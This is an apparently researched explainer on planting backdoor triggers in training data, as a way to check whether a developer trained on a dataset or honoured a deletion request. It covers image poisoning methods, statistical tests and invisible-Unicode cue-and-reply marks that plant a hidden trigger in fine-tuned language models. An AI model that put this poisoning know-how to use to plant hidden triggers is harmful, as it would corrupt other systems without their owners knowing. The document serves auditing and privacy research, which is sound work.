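# Backdoor triggers as a test of data use and data removal in machine learning

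## What is a planted-trigger test, and what is it meant to show?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from altered training samples. It makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger may be a few changed pixels in an image or a few inserted words in a text. The model behaves as usual on inputs without it. Security researchers described backdoors as a form of attack in 2017, and others have since used them to trace the use of data. Someone can add samples containing a trigger to a dataset, then later query a model with the trigger and look for the planted response. If the model gives that response, a developer probably trained it on the dataset. If the response disappears after a deletion request, the developer may have removed the data's effect.

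People who run such tests usually care about the genuine (unaltered) samples rather than the planted (altered) samples included with them. The main difficulty with the method is determining whether what happens to the planted samples is evidence of what happens to the genuine ones.

Suppose a user contributes 100 photographs to a company that trains an image classifier with ten classes, one of which is "ship". Before uploading, the user picks 50 photographs that show no ships, sets the same four pixels to white in each, and labels all 50 "ship". The user uploads the other 50 unchanged, with correct labels. Months later, the user asks the company to delete all 100.

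### How a model learns a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the basic method on a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. They copied a share of the training images, added one or more bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on the copies and originals together. In one version the false label was always the next digit up, so a 3 with the trigger was labelled a 4. The network gave the false label for more than 99% of triggered test images. Its error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the planted images, so checking its accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor. The attack still worked when planted images made up only 10% of the training set. Larger shares made the backdoor more reliable but increased errors on ordinary digits.

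The training algorithm works as usual, adjusting the model's parameters to reduce its errors on the training samples. The features of a cat don't help the model fit a cat photograph labelled "ship". The four white pixels do help, because they occur in all 50 mislabelled photographs and almost nowhere else, so a rule that links them to "ship" fits the whole group. Since the rule depends on the pixels and not the cat, it also applies to new photographs that contain them.

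Gu and colleagues found traces of such rules inside their networks. In the digit classifier, some first-layer filters appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. In a traffic sign classifier, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. A backdoor can therefore rely partly on its own filters or neurons, which is an early reason to doubt that it and everything else the model learned from the same user must persist or disappear together.

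The attacker in *BadNets* controlled the whole training process, which a user who uploads photographs does not. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that such control is unnecessary. Its attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the data and could only add samples. About 50 planted images among some 600,000 gave a face recognition system a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) needed about 75 images, or 0.15% of the training set, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. These results make it plausible that fifty photographs from a single user can be enough to plant a backdoor.

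In all these experiments the planted samples carry wrong labels, and a person who looks through the data may spot them. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) distinguishes these "dirty-label" backdoors from "clean-label" ones, in which the altered image keeps its correct label. A model learns clean-label triggers less readily because it can classify the image from its ordinary features, such as a ship's hull. Turner and colleagues first tried adding the trigger to correctly labelled images of the target class, and it failed. Even with a quarter of the class altered, the backdoor worked more than half the time for only one of the ten classes.

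Turner and colleagues then made the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. They either used a generative network to blend each image slightly towards another class or added a small perturbation computed to mislead a classifier. With perturbations, 75 altered images were enough to make the backdoor work more than half the time for half of the classes. When they removed the trigger from the planted images, the network's loss on them stayed high throughout training because it had learned the trigger and little of what the pictures showed. What a model learns from a planted sample can therefore be very different from what it learns from an ordinary photograph.

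Clean-label backdoors generally need more altered samples and still succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). They suit an owner who does not want to publish false labels, and *Did You Train on My Dataset* (2023) used them to mark text, image and audio datasets.

### The attack success rate

The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs carrying the trigger to which the model gives the planted answer. The name comes from the security literature, and it has stuck even where nobody is attacking anything. Turner and colleagues define it so as to leave out inputs that belong to the target class anyway:

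ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

Here x is a test input with true label y, T(x) is the same input with the trigger added, f is the model and t is the target label. Chen and colleagues' earlier definition has no such exclusion.

The exclusion matters most when the rate is low. Suppose the user tests a model that has never seen the four pixels, with triggered photographs drawn evenly from the ten classes. An accurate model will answer "ship" for the ships and for little else, which gives an ASR of about 10%. Leaving out the ships lowers the ASR to nearly zero. Neither number is a sign of a backdoor. An ASR means little until it is compared with the baseline rate, the ASR of a comparable model that never saw the planted samples. *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) contains the closest published match to the user's case, a deletion test on CIFAR-10 with four-pixel triggers. The ASR was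 95.67% for users whose data stayed in and 7.75% for users whose data the model had never seen.

### Influence and unlearning

The influence of a set of samples is the difference between the model trained with them and the model trained without them. A backdoor is an unusually easy influence to detect, because there is no reason for a model trained without the planted samples to react to the four pixels at all. By contrast, an unaltered photograph of a dog may only slightly change how the model classifies other dogs.

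Machine unlearning is the removal of such influence from a trained model. The samples to be removed form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. In the user's case, the forget set contains all 100 photographs, planted and genuine. The standard of success is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set only. Because training involves chance, such as the order of the samples, the same data yield a somewhat different model on every run. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines exact unlearning as producing a model that follows the same distribution as the models retraining could have produced. This distribution is written A(D \ F), where A is the training procedure, D the full training set and F the forget set.

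Full retraining meets this definition but takes a lot of computation. Another exact method reduces the computation by dividing the data into shards and training a separate sub-model on each. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the sub-models whose shards held the deleted samples. Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model until it resembles a retrained one, for example by training it to do worse on the forget set. The adjusted model may resemble the retrained one in its parameters or only in its behaviour on certain inputs, and two models can behave alike on those inputs even if their parameters differ.

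Membership inference, another way to look for leftover influence, means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given sample was in its training data. The guess usually relies on models' tendency to be more accurate and more confident on samples they have trained on. Membership inference needs no preparation, and the user could try it on any of the 50 untouched photographs. In a trigger test, the user instead queries the model with new photographs that carry the four pixels. The result shows whether the model follows the rule about the pixels, and the user can only infer from this whether the samples that taught the rule still influence the model.

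### From attack to data test

Within a year of *BadNets*, researchers had found a constructive use for backdoors. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) described how companies that sell trained models can identify illegal copies. A company teaches its model wrong answers to a secret set of inputs, then queries a suspicious copy with those inputs to identify the model as its own. A cryptographic commitment, which locks the secret in advance without revealing it, lets the company prove that it did not make up the set afterwards. This kind of mark is a watermark on the model, planted by the party that trains it.

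Proposals to put the mark in the data came two years later. In March 2020, *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, the first version of *Athena*, proposed using planted samples to check deletion. In October 2020, *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* proposed planting them in public datasets, so that anyone who trained on the data would unknowingly train the backdoor into the model. *Membership Inference via Backdooring* (2022) proposed the same method for individual data owners, who mark some of their own samples and later need only the model's answers to queries.

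The demand for deletion tests comes largely from law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, interpret this right as covering the data's effect on trained models. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, point out that deleting a record from storage leaves that effect in place. The person who made the request rarely sees how the company trains its models, and the company has reasons not to remove the effect, because removal takes computation and may make the model less accurate.

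Many public datasets are free only for academic or educational use. A dataset owner who suspects that a commercial model was trained on such data can often query the model but cannot inspect its training. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses a planted response as evidence that the model's developer trained on the protected data. This procedure is called dataset ownership verification.

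Designers of unlearning algorithms also want tests, even when nobody suspects cheating. Approximate methods give up some thoroughness for speed, so a designer has to measure how much influence the deleted data still has on the model. Planted samples are convenient because the experimenter knows which samples taught the response and can express its strength as one percentage. But in November 2026, Zhou and colleagues judged that machine unlearning still lacks a verification method that is both broadly applicable and accurate.

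### Three claims that need separate evidence

Suppose that the user tests the classifier twice, each time with 100 new triggered photographs that show no ships. Before the deletion request the model answers "ship" 95 times. Afterwards it does so twice, and two is also the baseline. It is tempting to conclude that the company used the user's photographs and has now removed them. That conclusion contains three claims:

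- The model learned from the 50 planted photographs.
- The influence of the 50 planted photographs is now gone.
- The influence of the 50 untouched photographs is gone too.

The gap between 95% and the baseline rate is evidence that the model learned from the planted photographs. If the baseline comes from a comparable model, this evidence is strong, because a model has few other ways to acquire a link between four arbitrary pixels and ships. But it covers only the planted photographs. If the company had discarded the other 50 as duplicates before training, the user would have measured the same 95%.

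A return to the baseline rate is weaker evidence that the planted influence is gone. Influence means any difference from a model trained without the samples, and the ASR measures only one such difference, the response to the trigger. *TruVRF* (2024), which classes backdoor checks as an indirect form of verification, also warns that a developer's defences against backdoors may erase this response. The company would then appear to have honoured a removal request that it had ignored. To support the claim of removal, the user would need to know what the company did, or to compare the model with a retrained one in other ways too.

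The claim about the untouched photographs lies furthest from anything the user measured. None of them carries the trigger, and none taught the model to connect the pixels with ships. The company could have trained the final model on any of four selections from the user's photographs:

| User's photographs in the training set | ASR | Influence of the 50 untouched photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | High | Present |
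| Only the 50 planted | High | Absent |
| Only the 50 untouched | Baseline | Present |
| None | Baseline | Absent |

The user can tell from the ASR whether the planted photographs were in the training set, but not whether the untouched ones were. A company that noticed 50 oddly labelled images and dropped only those would pass the test while still training its model on the other 50.

A baseline ASR shows that all 100 photographs were removed only if the company treated planted and untouched photographs alike and the treatment worked equally well on both. Retraining from scratch without any of the forget set guarantees both conditions. If the company uses approximate unlearning, the conditions have to be checked empirically, because a sharp rule about four pixels may fade at a different rate from a diffuse shift in how the model classifies dogs. Xue and colleagues also note that methods of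 this type usually measure the collective response to a group of planted samples, which makes it difficult to establish whether a model has forgotten any particular one.

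## How can a trigger show that a model was trained on a dataset?

Dataset ownership verification requires no access to a suspect model beyond its answers to queries. Researchers in this field often call the trigger a watermark or a mark.

The method of Li and colleagues, which several later schemes follow, has four steps:

1. The owner chooses a trigger and a target class, picks a small share of the samples at random, adds the trigger to them and changes their labels to the target class.
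2. The owner publishes this version of the dataset instead of the original, without revealing the trigger.
3. When a suspect model appears, the owner gathers inputs from outside the target class and makes a second copy of each, with the trigger added.
4. The owner sends both copies to the model and compares the answers.

The pairs in step 3 remove noise caused by the images themselves. The model may partly mistake a blurred photograph of a white van for a ship, with or without the trigger. Both copies show the same van, so any difference between the two answers comes from the trigger alone.

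### Two tests for two kinds of access

Some services return a probability for every class. Li and colleagues then compare two hypotheses:

H₀: P_w = P_b + τ

H₁: P_w > P_b + τ

P_b is the probability that the model gives to the target class for the clean copy, P_w is the same probability for the copy with the trigger, and τ is a margin that the owner sets in advance. The owner runs a one-sided paired t-test by averaging the differences P_w − P_b over all pairs, subtracting τ and dividing by the standard error. The owner then converts this statistic to a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis H₀ were true. If the p-value is below a chosen significance level, usually 0.05, the owner rejects H₀ and concludes that the developer trained the model on the dataset.

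The test uses a margin, τ, because almost any patch on a picture changes a model's probabilities slightly, and with enough queries even a tiny average change becomes statistically significant. Li and colleagues set τ to 0.2, so the trigger has to raise the probability of the target class by more than 20 percentage points on average.

They also worked out how high the ASR must be for the owner to reject H₀:

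√(m − 1) · (W − β − τ) − t · √(W − W²) > 0

W is the ASR, m is the number of pairs, β is an upper limit on P_b, and t is the critical value of the t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. If β is 0.05, τ is 0.2 and the significance level is 0.05, the owner needs an ASR of about 33% with 100 pairs, or about 40% with 30 pairs. A backdoor can therefore show that a model was trained on the dataset even if it works less than half the time.

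Other services return only the predicted label. For these, Li and colleagues check whether the triggered copies receive the target label, using the Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the observations instead of their sizes. The ranks come from the class numbers, whose order is arbitrary. This may be why they advise owners to choose a target class near the middle of the numbering. They did not derive a required ASR for this version, and they concede that it is less effective.

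### Results on images, text and graphs

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues put the trigger in 10% of each dataset and used 100 pairs per test. On CIFAR-10, the trigger raised the target probability by 0.93 to 0.99 in models trained on the marked data, with p-values from 10⁻⁵⁶ to 10⁻¹⁶³. The weakest image result came from using a translucent line as the trigger on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The ASR was 83% and the average rise was 0.72, but the p-value was still 10⁻²³. When the test used only the models' predicted labels, the p-values for image models trained on marked data never exceeded 0.018. Results were similarly clear for film reviews, encyclopedia entries and graphs of social networks.

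Planting the triggers lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by less than two percentage points. The drop was sometimes larger with other kinds of data. For example, one network's accuracy on a dataset of Reddit discussion graphs fell from 51.6% to 45.0%.

Li and colleagues ran two controls alongside these tests. They queried a marked model with a different trigger, to rule out that it reacted to any patch. They also used the right trigger on an independent model, trained without the planted samples, to rule out that every model reacts to this pattern. The p-value was 1 in every case. The earlier version of the method, *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, reported a 100% detection rate with 5% of the data planted and a margin of 0.5, but only for marked models, so that result doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag an independent model.

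### One contributor among many

*Membership Inference via Backdooring* deals with a person whose photographs are a tiny part of someone else's training set and who, unlike a dataset owner, cannot plant thousands of samples. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues let a single contributor plant 50 images among 50,000, each with a faint 3×3 white square and a false target label. The contributor later queries the model only 30 times, to avoid suspicion, and counts how often it gives the target label.

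The null hypothesis is that the ASR is no higher than 1/K, where K is the number of classes, which is what random guessing would give. The threshold follows from the same kind of formula as before, without the margin. For ten classes it is 23.3%, which in practice means eight of the 30 answers. A model that gave the target label exactly 10% of the time would reach eight in fewer than one test in a hundred. Hu and colleagues tried the method on images and on two sets of personal records:

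| Dataset | Planted samples | Share of training set | Threshold | ASR | Baseline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 50 | 0.1% | 23.3% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
| Location-30, visits to places, 30 classes | 8 | 0.2% | 14.1% | 68.9% | 0.9% |
| Purchase-100, shopping records, 100 classes | 157 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 87.2% | 0.1% |

For the two sets of records, the baseline rate is far below 1/K, so the threshold is conservative. On CIFAR-10, the rate is almost exactly 1/K, probably because the test images included some from the target class.

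A negative result is weak evidence that a developer left the data out. With only 30 queries, a contributor can miss a real case. At an ASR of 39.6%, about one test in 20 would yield fewer than eight target answers. Hu and colleagues tried five target classes, and one had an ASR of only 26.6%. A contributor who had picked that class would miss the backdoor about four times in ten. Shrinking the faint square to 2×2 pixels cut the ASR to 0.5%, even though the model had trained on the planted images.

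Several contributors can use the method at once. In a trial with ten contributors, each using a different trigger and target class, all ten exceeded the threshold. If each needs about 0.1% of the training set, at most 1,000 can use the method separately, but contributors with fewer samples can pool them under a shared trigger. *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) adapts the method to planted samples that keep their correct labels and uses the same 30 queries and significance level.

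### A mark without a fixed answer

A planted response is also a security vulnerability, because anyone who learns the trigger can make the model label any photograph a ship. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) proposed marks that cause errors without letting anyone choose which error.

In the simpler of the two versions, the owner adds the trigger to some images and gives each a random label. A model trained on them stops giving its usual answer when the trigger appears, and its answers scatter because the random labels don't link the trigger to any one class. In the other version, the owner keeps the correct labels and computes a faint perturbation for each image, designed so that models trained on these images give wrong and scattered answers to inputs with such perturbations.

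Using only images that the model classifies correctly without the mark, the owner now measures how far the mark lowers the probability of the true class. The owner claims that the model was trained on the dataset if the average fall is significantly greater than a margin of 0.25. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the average fall was 0.76 in models trained on the marked data and 0.002 in an independent model.

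Removing the fixed answer makes the evidence less distinctive, because many changes to a picture can make a classifier less sure of what it shows. In the controls for the version with correct labels, for example, a different mark lowered the true-class probability by 0.19 in a marked CIFAR-10 model, and the correct mark lowered it by 0.14 in an independent ImageNet model. Both drops are below the margin, but far closer to it than the typical control result for a fixed-answer trigger.

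### A small p-value is not a false-positive rate

In all these tests, the owner tests a single model on different images. A p-value of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ leaves practically no doubt that this model responds to the mark, but a developer who denies using the data can still ask how often models trained without it respond the same way. More queries to the suspect model can't answer this, because the answer depends on how those other models differ from one another.

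Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, set out this problem for attempts to convince a judge or another third party. They define the false-positive rate over the models that training could have produced without the data:

FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S | f trained without x ]

T(f, x) is the measurement on model f and data x, and S is the range of values that leads to an accusation. If half of all independent classifiers happened to associate some trigger with ships, one hundred queries to one of them would produce a tiny p-value, and an owner who relied on that p-value would accuse half of all innocent developers.

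The most direct way to estimate the false-positive rate is to test independent models, but published studies test few of them. Li and colleagues covered six datasets with two network designs each. If that amounts to 12 independent models, zero false alarms among them rule out only false-positive rates above about 22%, at 95% confidence. Their result is more convincing than this bound alone, because the shifts in the independent image models were about 0.001 or smaller, compared with a margin of 0.2, and because the triggers were arbitrary patterns with no natural link to the target class.

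Computer-optimised marks lack that second safeguard. *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) describes a scheme for chest X-rays, whose high resolution and uniform appearance make ordinary triggers either conspicuous or fragile. A neural network draws a different faint pattern on each planted X-ray. These X-rays all have the correct label "No Finding", meaning no disease. To test a model, the owner adds such patterns to X-rays without this label and checks whether the probability of "No Finding" rises.

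In models trained on the marked X-rays, the ASR was 100% and the probability rose by 0.84 on average. In an independent model, the probability also rose by an average of 0.26, slightly more than the margin of 0.25. Only the lack of statistical significance (p = 0.41) would have kept the owner from making a false accusation. A rival method came closer to a false alarm, with a rise of 0.29 and a p-value of 0.058.

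The outcome depended on the margin. The rise and p-value reported for X-Mark imply a standard error of about 0.028. With the margin of 0.2 that Li and colleagues used for their fixed-answer triggers, the same measurements would have given a p-value of about 0.02, and the owner would have accused a developer who had never used the marked data.

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the patterns resemble features that classifiers learn from chest X-rays anyway. Another possible explanation is that they trained the pattern generator against an ordinary classifier that had never seen a mark, and rewarded patterns that pushed this classifier towards "No Finding". Patterns that fool one unmarked model often fool others. The 100% ASR therefore partly measures how misleading the patterns are, and only the gap between 0.84 and 0.26 is evidence of training.

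The shifts in four of these experiments show how much the separation between trained and independent models varies:

| Mark and data | Margin | Shift in a model trained on the marked data | Shift in an independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.93 to 0.99 | about 0.001 or less |
| Untargeted, random labels, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.002 |
| Untargeted, correct labels, ImageNet subset | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
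| X-Mark, chest X-rays | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.26 |

### Innocent models trained on similar data

Among models that were not trained on the owner's dataset, those trained on similar data are often the hardest to rule out. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) treats them as a separate test case, more demanding than models trained on unrelated data.

Methods that don't mark the data are especially prone to error here. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership inference often labels close neighbours of a training sample as training samples. *Holmes* (2025) reports a similar failure of dataset inference, which looks for signs that a suspect model derives from a particular training set. Dataset inference wrongly linked models fine-tuned on different halves of CIFAR-10 in every case, even though the halves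 had no images in common.

The comparison data can mislead as well. To estimate a false-positive rate, researchers often apply membership inference to texts that appeared after the model's training ended. Zhang and colleagues object that such texts differ from older ones in topic and style, so a model may respond to them differently without having trained on either group. Huang, Wu and colleagues report this kind of problem in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026). They reworded real conversations between doctors and patients, fine-tuned a language model on them, and compared its scores on the real conversations with its scores on synthetic ones. The model had not trained on the synthetic conversations, but they looked more like training data, apparently because their simpler language is easier to predict.

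An arbitrary secret mark largely avoids this problem because similar data from another source does not contain the mark. However, *HoneyImage* (2025) points out that marking alters the data, sometimes visibly, and may make it less useful to legitimate users. Marks also cannot help an owner whose unmarked data has already leaked.

### Random marks and unused controls

Zhang and colleagues show that a data owner can obtain the false-positive rate from the way the mark was chosen. Measuring the rate directly would require retraining the model many times without the owner's data and counting how often it responds to the mark. This is not feasible for a large commercial model, because outsiders do not know the rest of the training set and each run would be too expensive.

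Suppose a news publisher draws one nine-digit number at random from all possible ones and hides it in the code of its web pages. Later the publisher measures how readily a language model predicts that number and ranks it among the alternatives. Whatever the model is like, at most k candidates can occupy the top k places. If the model did not learn from the published number, the draw was as likely to pick any other candidate, which gives

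FPR ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and a rule that the published one must come first, the publisher would wrongly accuse an innocent developer at most 1% of the time. The randomness lies in the owner's draw, so one suspect model is enough.

The same reasoning would work for image triggers. The owner could prepare 100 comparable patterns, pick one at random for the dataset and keep the other 99 unused. A model that responds to patches in general would also respond to the unused ones, so the published trigger would not stand out. Li and colleagues ran a small version of this check when they used a different trigger as a control.

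The bound holds only if the draw is truly random and affects the model solely through the data in question. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a thought experiment. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name from a list, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but never on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because the published name spread into reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles. The higher probability would therefore not prove that the model was trained on the books. Hidden, meaningless strings are safer because hardly anyone repeats them.

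*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) had already used random draws in this way to mark images. The method draws a secret random direction for each class in the space of features that a neural network computes from images. It changes the pixels of some images imperceptibly, so that their features move in their class's direction, and keeps their correct labels. A classifier trained on these images tilts slightly towards the secret directions.

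To detect the tilt, the owner measures the cosine similarity between each secret direction and the classifier's weights for that class. If the model never saw the marked images, the direction is random relative to those weights, so the similarity follows an exactly known distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the number of feature dimensions. In 512 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.044, so a similarity of 0.2 is very unlikely by chance. The owner then combines the p-values of all classes into one. When Sablayrolles and colleagues marked 1% of ImageNet, they obtained p-values below 10⁻⁴, and the model's accuracy changed by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

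Unlike the p-values from the paired t-test, these describe the chance of falsely accusing an innocent developer. But this version of the test needs the model's weights. Without them, the owner can check whether the model's loss is lower on marked images than on unmarked ones, or use many queries to train a copy of the model and examine the copy.

### Invisible marks in text

Language models that write free text have no fixed list of classes to choose from, so a trigger for them must produce another kind of response. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) use marks that consist of a "cue" and a "reply", both made of invisible Unicode characters. The owner scatters the cue between the words of one passage, and scatters the reply, along with the end of the cue, between the words of the next. Readers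 see the original text. Later the owner prompts a suspect model with passages that contain only the cue and checks the output for the reply.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on collections of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles. The models rarely produced the reply when only a few documents carried the mark, but the rate climbed steeply beyond some point. On blog posts, LLaMA gave the reply to 16% of prompts with 30 marked documents and to 69% with 40. Mistral's rates were 6% and 28%. A low rate can be enough to detect the mark, because the owner can send many prompts. With 30 marked news articles, Mistral gave the reply to only 4% of prompts, yet the estimated chance of missing the mark across the whole collection was below 1%.

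The number of marked documents seemed to matter more than their share of the total. Adding unmarked documents until the marked ones made up as little as 0.25% did not steadily reduce the response.

The owner of a dataset can control false positives with a ranking, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. The owner receives a set of candidate marks, uses one at random and keeps the others as controls. A trusted third party records a cryptographic commitment to the chosen mark, so the owner cannot switch to a more favourable one after seeing the results. In the main experiment, with 40 marked documents in most settings and 60 in one, the test detected 29 of 30 marks. None of the 99 unused marks produced a reply in more than 100,000 prompts.

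This is a detection rate of 96.7% with no observed false positives, but using 100 candidates guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most 1%. To guarantee a rate of at most one in 10,000, the owner would need to test 10,000 candidates. A developer who knows about the marks can also delete invisible characters before training. The experiments cover only fine-tuning, where a small dataset has a strong effect, and not the much larger initial training of a language model. Both limits raise the risk of missing real use, but not of false accusations.

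### From the mark to the rest of the dataset

Even a sound test with a low false-positive rate shows only that the mark reached the model. The developer may never have downloaded the original dataset, but may have used another collection that contained copies of the owner's files. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Forging the Unforgeable* that ownership marks can also be counterfeited, so an owner needs independent proof of when the mark was made. *LiteGuard* (2026), which presents a method for recognising stolen models, treats a positive result as preliminary evidence for further investigation. It recommends stricter thresholds where a false accusation would do serious harm, although these miss more real cases.

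The test measures only the model's response to planted samples, so any use of the genuine samples has to be inferred from how the developer selected data. If the owner spread the planted samples at random and the developer could not recognise them, any selection that ignores the marks takes roughly the same fraction of planted and genuine samples. For example, a developer who trained on a random tenth of the dataset would have used about a tenth of each. In that case, a clear response to the trigger is good evidence that the developer also trained on genuine samples, though it cannot identify which ones.

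This argument is weaker when the planted samples stand out, because a developer may remove them and train on the rest, and the test would then miss that use of the data. A model trained on none of the genuine samples could also respond strongly to the trigger, but only if the developer kept the oddly labelled images and discarded the genuine ones. That seems unlikely for a whole dataset but more plausible for a single contributor's few photographs.

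## How can a user check that a provider deleted their data?

A user who has asked a provider to delete their data hopes to find that the model no longer gives the planted response. This is harder to establish than the presence of the response, which a dataset owner looks for in a suspect model. The test can also come out negative because the trigger never worked well or because the user sent too few queries.

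Users have few other ways to check. Xue and colleagues compared verification methods for unlearning and found that those with provable guarantees generally need the model's parameters or training records, which commercial providers rarely share. Users also can't always trust a provider's claim that it deleted their data. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites the photo storage company Everalbum and the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which kept personal data after people had asked them to delete it.

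### From upload to test

Sommer and colleagues designed Athena for users who can only upload data and query the finished model. Each participating user picks a trigger and a target label at random and keeps both secret. The trigger is four pixels in an image or four words near the end of a text. The user adds it to some samples, changes those samples' labels to the target label and uploads them with the rest.

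After the deletion request, the user sends the model n new inputs that carry the trigger and counts how many answers match the target label. The user sends these queries through an anonymous connection so that the provider cannot tell who is asking. Neither the provider nor the other users have to change anything.

The user judges the number of hits against two probabilities:

p = Pr[ hit | the provider kept the data ]

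q = Pr[ hit | the provider deleted the data ]

In other words, p is the ASR of a model that still contains the planted samples' influence, and q is the baseline rate.

To estimate p, the user queries the model with the trigger before requesting deletion. If the result is close to random guessing, either the trigger did not work or the provider never trained on the data, and a later test would be pointless. To estimate q, the user can try the trigger before uploading anything, if the service is already running. Otherwise, the user can query the model with a second trigger that nobody has planted, but a model not trained on the user's own trigger may respond to that one differently.

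Estimates from a few dozen queries are rough. A user who gets 25 hits in 30 queries would estimate p at 83%, but the true value could be as low as 68% at 95% confidence. Sommer and colleagues show that assuming a lower p and a higher q than measured understates the strength of the test, which is safer than overstating it.

### Deletion as the null hypothesis

Athena's null hypothesis, H₀, is that the provider deleted the data. The alternative, H₁, is that the provider kept it. The test can therefore go wrong in two ways:

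α = Pr[ reject H₀ | the provider deleted the data ]

β = Pr[ accept H₀ | the provider kept the data ]

The user can wrongly conclude that an honest provider kept the data (a false alarm, with probability α) or that a provider that ignored the request deleted it (a miss, with probability β). The user first sets an upper limit for α and then calculates β.

This choice gives the provider the benefit of the doubt, so a pass does not by itself prove deletion. Sommer and colleagues call 1 − β the "deletion confidence", but it is the probability of catching a provider that kept the data, not the probability that the provider deleted it.

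If the user draws the test inputs at random, each answer is a hit with the same probability r, independently of the others. The number of hits X then follows a binomial distribution:

Pr[ X = k ] = C(n, k) · r^k · (1 − r)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n queries, and r equals q after deletion and p without it. If the user rejects H₀ from c hits upwards, the two error probabilities are

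α = Σ C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n − k), summed from k = c to n

β = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = 0 to c − 1

The user picks the smallest c that keeps α within the limit.

Suppose that the user with the 100 photographs sends 30 queries, estimates q at 0.10 and accepts a false-alarm probability of at most 0.001. An honest provider's model would produce three hits on average. The table shows what happens at different cut-offs:

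| Hits needed to reject deletion | False alarm (q = 0.10) | Miss if p = 0.75 | Miss if p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0078 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.0020 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.00009 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.89 |

A threshold of nine hits would exceed the limit, so the user concludes that the provider kept the data only if there are ten or more hits. A provider that kept the data escapes detection about 3 times in 10 million if the trigger works three times out of four, but 80% of the time if the trigger works only one time in four.

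How strongly a pass supports deletion therefore depends on p. If the user initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the provider deleted the data, a pass raises that probability to more than 99.9999% when p is 0.75, but only to about 55% when p is 0.25.

The user can improve a weak test by sending more queries. With p at 0.25 and q at 0.10, about 250 queries would bring both error probabilities below 0.001. Leaving photographs of ships out of the test lowers the baseline rate, q, and may help even more. If q fell to 0.01 and p stayed at 0.25, four hits out of 30 would be enough to reject deletion, and the chance of a miss would fall from 80% to about 4%.

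### A slip in the published formula

Sommer and colleagues combine these steps in a single theorem, which gives the probability of catching a provider that kept the data:

1 − β = 1 − Σₖ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) · H[ Σₗ C(n, l) · q^l · (1 − q)^(n − l) ≤ 1 − α ]

The outer sum runs over the number of hits k, from 0 to n. The inner sum runs from l = 0 to k and gives the probability of at most k hits after deletion. H is a step function that equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so it selects the values of k at which the provider passes.

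As written, the formula sets the cut-off one hit too low. In the example, the probability of at most eight hits after deletion is 0.9980, which is below the threshold of 0.999, so the provider passes with eight hits. The probability of at most nine hits is 0.9995, so the provider fails with nine. But an honest provider has a 0.0020 probability of getting nine or more hits, so the user would falsely accuse it at twice the agreed limit. The inner sum should stop at k − 1, with a strict inequality. The user would then reject the claim of deletion only if the probability of at least that many hits after deletion was at most 0.001.

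The slip seems to affect only the notation. For CIFAR-10, the published chance of a miss is 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴, which matches the correct cut-off of nine hits for that dataset's q. Taken literally, the formula would give a cut-off of eight and a chance of about 7 × 10⁻²⁶.

### Results on six datasets

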